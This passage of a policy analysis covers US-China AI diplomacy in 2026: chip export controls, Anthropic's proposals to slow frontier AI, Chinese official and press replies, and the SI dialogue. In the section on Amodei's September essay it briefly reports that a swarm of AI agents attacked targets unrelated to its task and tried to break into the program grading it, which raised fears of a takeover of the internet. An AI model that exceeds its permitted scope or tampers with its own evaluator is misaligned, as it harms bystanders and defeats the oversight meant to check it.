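Washington said both chip decisions would help American business and keep Chinese developers on American technology. The Treasury received a share of the sales revenue, and Lutnick linked the H20 decision to rare-earth magnets. The public record contains no American request that China limit its training runs, accept safety tests or attend talks on AI in return for the chips. Beijing therefore never had to choose between more computing power and a faster AI programme.

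Beijing had to decide how much it valued access to the H20 and H200. Refusing them meant that Chinese companies paid inflated prices on the unofficial market or worked with less suitable hardware, and some training presumably happened later than it could have. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Beijing put self-reliance ahead of quick access to these chips. It doesn't show that Beijing would refuse better chips on firmer terms. Trump suggested in November 2026 that the US might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. An offer of current chips, or of equipment for making them, would be worth much more to China, and Washington has offered neither.

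Beijing may have turned down the H200 partly to get a better offer. Huang's comment about degraded chips fits this, since he believed China would hold out for something stronger. But if Beijing were only bargaining, it would probably have told Washington what it wanted. Lin Jian did not name a chip when a journalist gave him the chance, and the reported preference for Chinese processors in inference makes sense whether or not a better offer arrives.

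Chinese officials had long described the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. When Washington eased them to allow H20 sales, the US commerce secretary said the sales were meant to keep China dependent. Someone in Beijing who believed him would suspect American motives whether the controls were tight or loose, so easing them would do little to change that person's mind about a later proposal for AI restraint.

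The United States and China agreed to the Busan truce despite their suspicion of each other, because each could restore its own measure if the other cheated. China would have no such protection if it slowed its AI development in return for chips. If Washington broke its promise, China could resume training at full speed but could not recover the lost months.

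## Anthropic's two proposals of 2026 and the Chinese response

Washington agreed to sell China the H20 and the H200 without asking for restraint in AI development. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, asked Washington to do nearly the opposite. In May the company urged the government to tighten chip controls to secure a longer American lead. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for both slower progress at the frontier and tight controls on China. Chinese officials, editors and scholars replied within days, and their replies are probably the best-documented Chinese response to an American proposal to slow AI development.

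### The May paper and the longer lead

*2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published on 14 May, describes two possible versions of the year 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened export controls, disrupted unauthorised distillation and promoted American AI at home and abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not have models comparable to the American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has loosened its export controls or left the gaps in them open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

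In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead in AI at several months or more, and wrote that the US and its allies might "lock in" a longer one if they acted soon. If "several months" means six, the company was proposing to at least double the lead, to 12 months, and perhaps quadruple it, to 24. A Chinese reader who said that Anthropic wanted to freeze the existing gap would have understated its aim.

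Anthropic asked for stricter rules and more enforcement money to curb chip smuggling and Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and to close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation without permission is illegal. It argued that chip controls would help prevent such distillation too, because a developer needs a certain amount of compute to distil another company's model effectively.

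The paper does not suggest that American companies slow down, so it was not a conditional offer. But Anthropic did connect an American lead with safety, arguing that when two countries are nearly level, companies release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. A comfortable lead could relieve the pressure on American companies, as in the "Subversion" case in Roussel and colleagues' model. It would do little to relieve the pressure on Chinese companies, which would have more reason to hurry if they were eighteen months behind than six.

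Anthropic supported AI safety talks with Chinese experts and thought they would go best if the US had a large lead, because Washington would have more leverage and more influence over Chinese practice. The record so far doesn't support this, since the Geneva talks produced very little even though the American lead was comfortable. But one meeting can't settle the matter, and influence over researchers may work differently from influence over governments. Chinese engineers might well copy safety methods from whoever has the strongest models.

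The paper came out on the day of a welcome banquet in Beijing for the American visitors to the May summit. Science and Technology Daily (2026), the newspaper of China's science ministry, called it "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Researchers at a centre for AI governance at Fudan University had concluded from the summit, more hopefully, that the chip controls were shifting from blanket restriction towards selective, conditional approval, a shift that Anthropic was asking Washington to reverse. They reasoned that American companies wanted to sell their second-best chips.

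Americans criticised the paper as well. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI debates, compared Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma and accused the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

Chinese diplomats already knew one of Anthropic's advocates, Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva before joining the company. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly to extend the American lead. Anthropic spoke only for itself, but an official who remembered Geneva could easily have heard its requests as a continuation of American policy.

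### What Chinese readers knew of Anthropic by September

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, to selected partners because it feared misuse. A commentary on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, argued that the decision's most immediate effect was to solidify "global AI technological hegemony". American restraint can therefore look like dominance even when, as here, it does not involve chip controls.

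Anthropic itself wrote in May that if a Chinese developer had reached this level first, Beijing could have used the model to penetrate American infrastructure. A Chinese security official can easily apply the same reasoning to Washington and Chinese infrastructure.

Anthropic had also shut Chinese businesses out of its products. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities in restricted countries such as China. In June 2026 foreigners lost access to two Anthropic models, an event that Zvi's *AI #173* listed as a White House pause on AI deployment. Chinese companies already had no authorised access, but the event gave Beijing another example, after the H20, of an American product that foreign customers could lose because of a decision in Washington.

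Amodei published another essay that June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that legislation moves too slowly for a technology that improves exponentially. The Decoder, a German technology site, compared it to a "Cold War playbook" because it described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out. Global Times used the same phrase three months later. Researchers at Fudan University examined the commercial interests behind Anthropic's positions and asked how far the government's later measures had exposed a gap between AI companies' safety claims and their interests. Chinese scholars were therefore already suspicious of Anthropic's motives before it proposed a slowdown.

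In July, critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business by seeking a ban on open-weight models, which include the strongest Chinese models. According to The Next Web (2026), Amodei replied that the company had never supported a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He called instead for action against chip smuggling and distillation, arguing that China could not train models more powerful than America's without American chips.

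Employees of the leading AI companies made their own appeal that month in a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei later adopted. A copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Chinese officials do not seem to have replied publicly. Because the statement asked for no chip controls, a condemnation from them would have been good evidence that the freeze reading does not depend on such controls.

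### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for his change of mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other reason was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

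He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models could, so he now believed that companies would make good use of extra time. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
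2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law stands in the way of some agreements.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that companies would continue training models and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". He did not insist that governments and companies take the steps in order.

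The New Indian Express reports that he divided coordination with China into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. The third level includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but each government would have to let evaluators the other trusted into its leading companies, and neither had accepted anything close to that in Geneva or Lima.

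The essay also listed measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to let China buy powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation.

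He was open that the measures were meant to hold China back. If governments and companies carried them out well, he wrote, they would "widen America's lead significantly" over the following three to five years, which he described as the period when AI would matter most in geopolitics. The quotation comes from a hostile source, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, but it is consistent with his call, reported elsewhere, for a lead "as large as possible". But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

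### The distillation dispute and the "hegemony" remark

A few days before the essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on distillation, accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Anthropic had made the accusation in more detail in May, writing that Chinese companies had opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. It called this industrial espionage and cited a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saved Chinese companies from building their own supply of training data.

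China's commerce ministry answered the American agencies on 9 September. It said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, that distillation was a normal technical and commercial practice, and that Washington was applying double standards. It also called the accusation "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI".

According to Global Times, the ministry made this remark about distillation, several days before Amodei's essay appeared. Stan cites Global Times but reported the remark as the ministry's verdict on the essay. It was a routine protest against an accusation by three American agencies, whereas accusing a chief executive's blog post of hegemony would have shown unusual alarm at the idea of a slowdown.

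The ministry's statement was a reply about copying model outputs, but it also accused the United States of trying to "monopolize computing power". The ministry evidently regarded the chip controls and the distillation complaints as parts of one policy. Anthropic did too, since it described smuggled or rented chips and unauthorised distillation as the two channels that kept Chinese models close to American ones.

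The ministry was right that distillation is common, since developers often use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. But the Americans objected to Chinese companies doing it without permission and through fake accounts, and defending the technique in general does not answer their objection. By mid-September, NDTV reported, the Trump administration had not imposed sanctions or added companies to the Entity List over systematic distillation.

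### Replies to the essay

Several Chinese statements appeared within a week of each other, and press reports sometimes ran them together.

| Date in September 2026 | Statement | Did it answer the essay? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Commerce ministry on "technological hegemony" | No, it answered the American advisory on distillation |
| 12 or 13 | Article by Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Probably not |
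| 13 | Global Times editorial | Yes |
| 13 | Global Times interviews with Xiang Ligang, Xiao Qian and Liu Shaoshan | Yes |
| 14 | Foreign ministry spokesperson | Yes, after a question at a press conference |
| 14 | China Daily editorial | Yes |
| 14 | Updated AI safety framework | Almost certainly not |

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the government's only direct reply. He said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In the remarks that news agencies carried, he did not mention chips or accuse Amodei of trying to preserve an American lead. His reply deserves more weight than the newspaper articles, but it is milder than any of them and does not commit the government to the freeze reading.

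The Global Times editorial stated that reading in full, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to the editorial, which NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes at length, Amodei's real aims were to curb Chinese AI, uphold American hegemony and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei's own words support the first charge and partly support the second. The third is wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated, because his third step tries to bring China into an agreement. The editorial also argued that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting Chinese cooperation.

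China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper written mainly for foreigners, made a different argument. It said Washington's chip and equipment restrictions had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so restrictions were now moving to software, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's proposal over the weekend, and China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing who may join.

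The comparison with a club is fair because, under Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards without China, which might later face rules it had no part in writing. The charge of coordination is weaker, since executives can endorse an essay without having planned it together. Despite its suspicion of Amodei, the state-run China Daily also wanted China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the official AI talks planned for later that month.

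Global Times also asked three specialists for comment. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called Amodei's argument "biased and contradictory". Xiang said Amodei admitted that a global slowdown would need Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Cooperation and such restrictions are not strictly incompatible. In 1972 the United States signed its first SALT agreements with Moscow while it and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But the two nuclear arsenals were roughly comparable by then, so the agreements did not leave the Soviet Union far behind.

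Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company. Chinese open-source models were challenging the company on cost and performance and competing for developers, so restrictions on China would also help Anthropic's business. Xiao had nevertheless argued the same year that China and the United States should work together on AI safety.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, also pointed to commercial motives. He said a company that persuades people its technology will decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. But he also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously, and that safety rules need not be a zero-sum contest.

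People's Daily Online republished the Global Times report on 14 September as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The site belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, so the authorities were evidently content for this message to spread.

Only Xiang built his case on the chip controls and the wider lead. Xiao and Liu mostly suspected Anthropic of seeking profit, and easing the controls would not remove that suspicion. If their view is common among the scholars who advise Beijing, even a proposal without chip restrictions would meet distrust if it came from an American AI company.

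### Anthropic's interest

Americans had the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. Other American companies had also found the contest with China useful. According to Transformer, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page advertisement telling him that America had to win the "AI War".

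Anthropic would gain from several of its requests. Chip controls and action against distillation weaken Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models, and limits agreed among today's leading companies might make it harder for others to overtake them. Anthropic also had little Chinese business to lose, because it had itself barred Chinese-owned customers. But slower progress would cost it sales, and the evaluators it agreed to admit could publish embarrassing findings.

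These interests are a good reason to be careful with Amodei's claims about how dangerous AI is and how much a slowdown would help, but they don't weaken his statement that the controls should widen America's lead. He had nothing to gain by admitting that to Chinese readers, and it is the most useful sentence in the essay for anyone arguing for the freeze reading.

### China's own warnings about AI

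Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In his article, he warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He referred to the technology of Anthropic and OpenAI, and also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

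The Korea Times dates Chen's article to Saturday, while KPBS, in a later version of the same report, dates it to Sunday. Amodei published on Saturday in American time, so if the Saturday date is right, Chen's article probably came first. If the Sunday date is right, Chen had only hours to write a reply, and neither report describes the article as one. The timing was most likely a coincidence.

Chen's fears about hacking tools give China a reason to want American companies to slow down, since every improvement in their models could strengthen those tools. But an American slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would also limit the AI that China could use for its own defence. Someone in Chen's position could therefore sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse one that came with tighter controls.

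On 14 September, the day Guo spoke of fearmongering, China released an updated AI safety framework, drafted by an official standards body under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to The Straits Times, the framework states that AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that the possibility of its development exceeding "human anticipation and control" demands attention and vigilance.

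Officials could not have written such a document in the two days after Amodei's essay, so part of the Chinese state had independently identified the danger that worried him most. It is therefore hard to attribute China's hostile response to a belief in Beijing that the danger is imaginary. But recognising a risk does not mean agreeing to slow down because of it, and the passages on recursive self-improvement quoted in the press call for vigilance, not for a limit on progress.

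Public support in China for Amodei's plan, if there was any, attracted little attention abroad. The nearest thing to sympathy for his diagnosis came from Liu Shengyu, a fierce critic of Anthropic who writes low-level software for AI chips at DeepSeek. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a blog post Liu published on 13 September spread widely. Liu expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. He wrote that other companies would carry on if he slowed down, so he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race".

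Amodei wants companies and governments to escape this same trap by slowing down together. Liu Shengyu concluded instead that developers should make the best AI open and cheap for everyone. He thought permanent control by Anthropic would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but found that commenters in China's technology community overwhelmingly supported Liu's post. Outlets including state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically.

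Zhang thinks that Chinese analysts look for business motives and anti-China plots because they underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. Amodei supports the export controls because he prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and expects AI to bring enormous power. A Chinese acquaintance in the AI field was baffled when Zhang explained this, and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

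Convincing Beijing of Amodei's sincerity would not necessarily help, because a company that believes the Communist Party must not lead in AI has no commercial reason to compromise. One that wants controls for profit might change its position when its business changes, just as Nvidia's sales interests led it to lobby for exports.

### How well the freeze reading fits the essay

The freeze reading can mean two things. The first, which the essay supports much better, is that Amodei's plan would keep America ahead and that he wants this. He said so himself, and he asked for the lead to widen, which goes beyond a freeze. For that to happen while American companies slow down, China would have to slow down even more.

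The second is that safety is a pretext. This is an inference, and the essay gives good reasons to doubt it. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators before any competitor did, and Amodei proposed agreements with China on bioweapons and other dangers. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, like the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, would require the same of both countries and not hold back China's AI in general.

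Amodei also gave reasons for combining restraint with controls. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead, they would risk losing control of AI, and that even if they avoided this they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as likely to escape human control when discussing safety but as an obedient weapon when discussing China, though the quoted passage covers both possibilities. Bauschard's complaint that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military dominance is stronger, because drones also require factories, minerals and trained soldiers.

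NDTV reports that Amodei told CBS News his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. His answer is the export controls, which slow China whether or not it agrees but also give it less reason to agree. KPBS reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the US wanted China's help on safety while restricting its access to advanced compute. Amodei's answer on chips was to keep the controls as they were.

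Some Western critics attacked the essay for the opposite reason, focusing on the American slowdown where Global Times had focused on the Chinese one. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's view that the US had to win. Which side is right about the effect depends on whether the controls would slow China as much as Amodei expected. Chinese progress up to Kimi K3 gives some reason to doubt that they would.

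### Washington rejected the slowdown and kept the controls

The United States government never adopted Amodei's plan. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, four days before the essay, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 13 September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

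NDTV noted that Trump and Amodei nevertheless agreed on the need to keep China from catching up. American policy was therefore closest to the part of the essay directed against China. Trump had kept the controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, though he had also allowed the H200 sales that Amodei opposed. An official in Beijing who wanted to explore a mutual slowdown would have found the controls already in force and no one in the American government offering a slowdown.

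The September replies are therefore limited evidence of Beijing's views on restraint, especially because they came ten days before a summit, when both governments had reason to avoid looking eager. Bessent's claim that China would not pause was equally untested.

Amodei did not change his position on chips afterwards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) summarises his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three bills Amodei supported: the MATCH Act, by then part of the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Amodei also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.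 A hotline can work while the chip controls stay in place, because neither country has to slow its AI development to use it.

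## The autumn 2026 summit and AI dialogue

During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up the hotline that Amodei praised. They also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, called the SI dialogue. Washington did not ease the chip controls in return, and Beijing did not publicly ask it to.

Four months earlier, on 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had announced after Trump's visit to Beijing that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing went ahead with the talks even though Chinese state media and commentators, as Asia Times (2026) reported in July, attributed Washington's interest to fear of losing the AI race and expected it to tighten its export controls further.

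### What the two governments published

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, before the leaders met. Late on 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry released its list of outcomes the next day, and it appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* adds what the White House wrote about rare earths.

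| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | agreed | agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" | both sides agreed to use it | not in the list |
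| Shortages of rare earths | both sides still working on American concerns | not in the list |
| Chip controls | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless. When asked about it, the Chinese ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The difference in the last row matters more, because China's statement after the 2024 Geneva talks included a complaint about American technology restrictions and the 2026 list does not.

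Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government defined an "incident". Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely reason to call. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

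Triolo also noted that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. China might gain more from the arrangement than the United States because American companies, which have more computing power and can run more agents, may well have more accidents to report.

### Why the chip controls stayed out of the talks

On 25 September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues", The Korea Times reported. Greer, who attended the AI talks in New York, said nobody had raised export controls there either. His wording leaves room to bargain over controls that Washington regards as purely commercial, but Washington has always defended the main chip controls on security grounds.

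Washington's refusal to bargain can't fully explain China's silence. American officials had also refused before Geneva, yet the Chinese delegation complained there. Chan found the silence "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He thinks the 2022 rules may have surprised Beijing, but that China has since made enough progress on its own chips to be more comfortable with the existing controls. Chinese suppliers' growing share of the domestic server market supports this view. But Beijing was still fighting the MATCH Act, so any such comfort did not extend to new restrictions.

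Another plausible explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect the trade truce. In September the two governments extended the truce and arranged tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A dispute over chips could have put both at risk and alienated Trump, whom some in Beijing evidently regarded as a restraining influence. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero of the French bank Natixis said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. On her account, Beijing has reason to tolerate existing controls if that helps to prevent new ones.

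Triolo suspects that Chinese officials sought private assurances about new controls during the visit. He adds that neither government would admit to progress on the subject, because critics at home would call it a concession. If he is right, the official texts do not reliably show what the leaders discussed.

Chinese officials did not drop the complaint altogether. After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI. He also said that China's idea of "fairness", one of three principles both governments had endorsed for their relationship, included "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. Wang was talking about relations in general, but this definition is hard to reconcile with the American aim Sullivan announced in 2022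 of keeping as large a lead as possible. It let Wang object to that aim without mentioning chips or embarrassing his hosts.

### China's draft controls on its own AI

On 16 October, three weeks after the summit, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. They had probably started work on it before the summit, since Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models.

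The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) and KSL, a news site in Utah, describe the main terms:

- Exporters would need permission to transfer the core technology, including parameters and source code, of certain models with at least 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance.
- The ministries would ban exports of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence.
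- Permission would also be necessary for technology used to design AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, or chips with advanced packaging.
- Open-source technology and published research would be exempt, and foreigners could go on using Chinese models through apps and websites.

The two reports differ on training data. According to The Straits Times, the restrictions on large or highly ranked models apply only if developers trained them on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leak could endanger security, the economy or public safety. KSL reports an outright ban on models trained on sensitive national data and possible restrictions on other models above the thresholds. A model with 3 trillion parameters, trained only on harmless public text and ranked outside the top ten, would be exempt under The Straits Times' account but could be restricted under KSL's.

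Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, but the exemption for open-source technology should let foreigners keep using its published parameters. The draft would restrict a company more if it kept a model of that size closed.

The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and to keep AI under human control. It denied aiming the measures at any country. According to The National, the public had until 15 November to comment, after which Beijing would announce a final version. A temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

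The draft makes it hard for China to keep objecting to American controls on the ground that a country has no right to withhold advanced AI technology for its security. Guo called the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 malicious suppression. Less than two years later, his government proposed to restrict closed models and exempt open ones, much as that rule had, also on security grounds.

Beijing can still object that American rules discriminate. Washington applies its strictest chip controls to China and a limited group of other countries, while the Chinese draft applies to every destination. The draft would also hold the United States back much less than the American controls hold back China. American developers have strong models of their own and can download many of the best Chinese ones, but China has no equally good replacement for the chips and machines it cannot buy. Beijing gives up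 little by treating all countries alike when its main rival doesn't depend on the technology. By contrast, when China restricted rare earths that American industry badly needed in 2025, it claimed authority even over goods made abroad.

Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told The National that the draft was a "new export restriction tool" and that Washington would eventually respond with restrictions of its own. Beijing could use the draft that way, since a draft is even easier to drop than the controls Beijing suspended at Busan. But the safety reasons may also be sincere, since the ministry's concerns were much the same as the dangers Chinese standards officials described in September.

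### A new American rule and a meeting in Shenzhen

In a New York speech on 10 November about the coming talks, Bessent said both sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that after the September summit he had also mentioned protocols for handling AI agents beyond human control and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. None of these subjects involves limiting AI development.

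Chinese officials asked for slightly more. On 23 October, Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such rules could restrain developers, but Wang did not propose any.

Days after Bessent's speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on rented chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore preparing safety talks with China while tightening the chip controls.

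Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing capacity. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 750 of them, a company could repeat DeepSeek's training of V3 in about five months, but a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese company can still rent enough capacity to experiment or train a model like those of 2024, but it needs Washington's permission to rent enough to train a frontier model.

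The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should manage disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately, to keep conflicts from escalating. Beijing had a good opportunity that week to abandon the AI talks if it saw the chip controls as a reason to do so. The threat and the welcome are consistent with a government that dislikes new controls but wants to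 keep the truce.

The meeting produced little detail on AI. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured at least some basic safeguards but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for lasting human control of the technology, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

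Bessent claimed a firmer result the day after the meeting, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the same interview, he described the agreement much more narrowly, as covering only "major" military operations. Global Times mentions no military agreement in its account of the meeting. If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the agreement will extend the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons to other uses of force and, like that pledge, require the same of both countries.

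No clear public record exists of a first formal session of the SI dialogue. The reports from Shenzhen describe neither a separate meeting nor any result from one. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Both governments had written in September of the "next" exchange, as if the talks in New York had been the first.

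### Belief or bargaining position

China agreed to the SI dialogue while most of the chip controls were in force, and Xi endorsed more cooperation on AI safety on the day Washington extended them. The controls evidently don't prevent talks about shared dangers. Washington asked for no limits on China's AI development, so whether China would accept any remains unknown. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen, he spoke against strong regulation.

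Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder. His view gives some reason to doubt that Beijing would have welcomed a request for limits, but it is an American's judgement of Chinese thinking.

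Beijing has protested loudly about the controls in public, but in September it let Washington keep them out of the AI talks. Chinese officials had raised the restrictions at Geneva, when they hoped to get some of them removed, but by September they had a truce to protect. This change could support the view that the freeze reading is only a bargaining position. The October draft also suggests that Beijing does not object in principle to controlling AI exports for security reasons.

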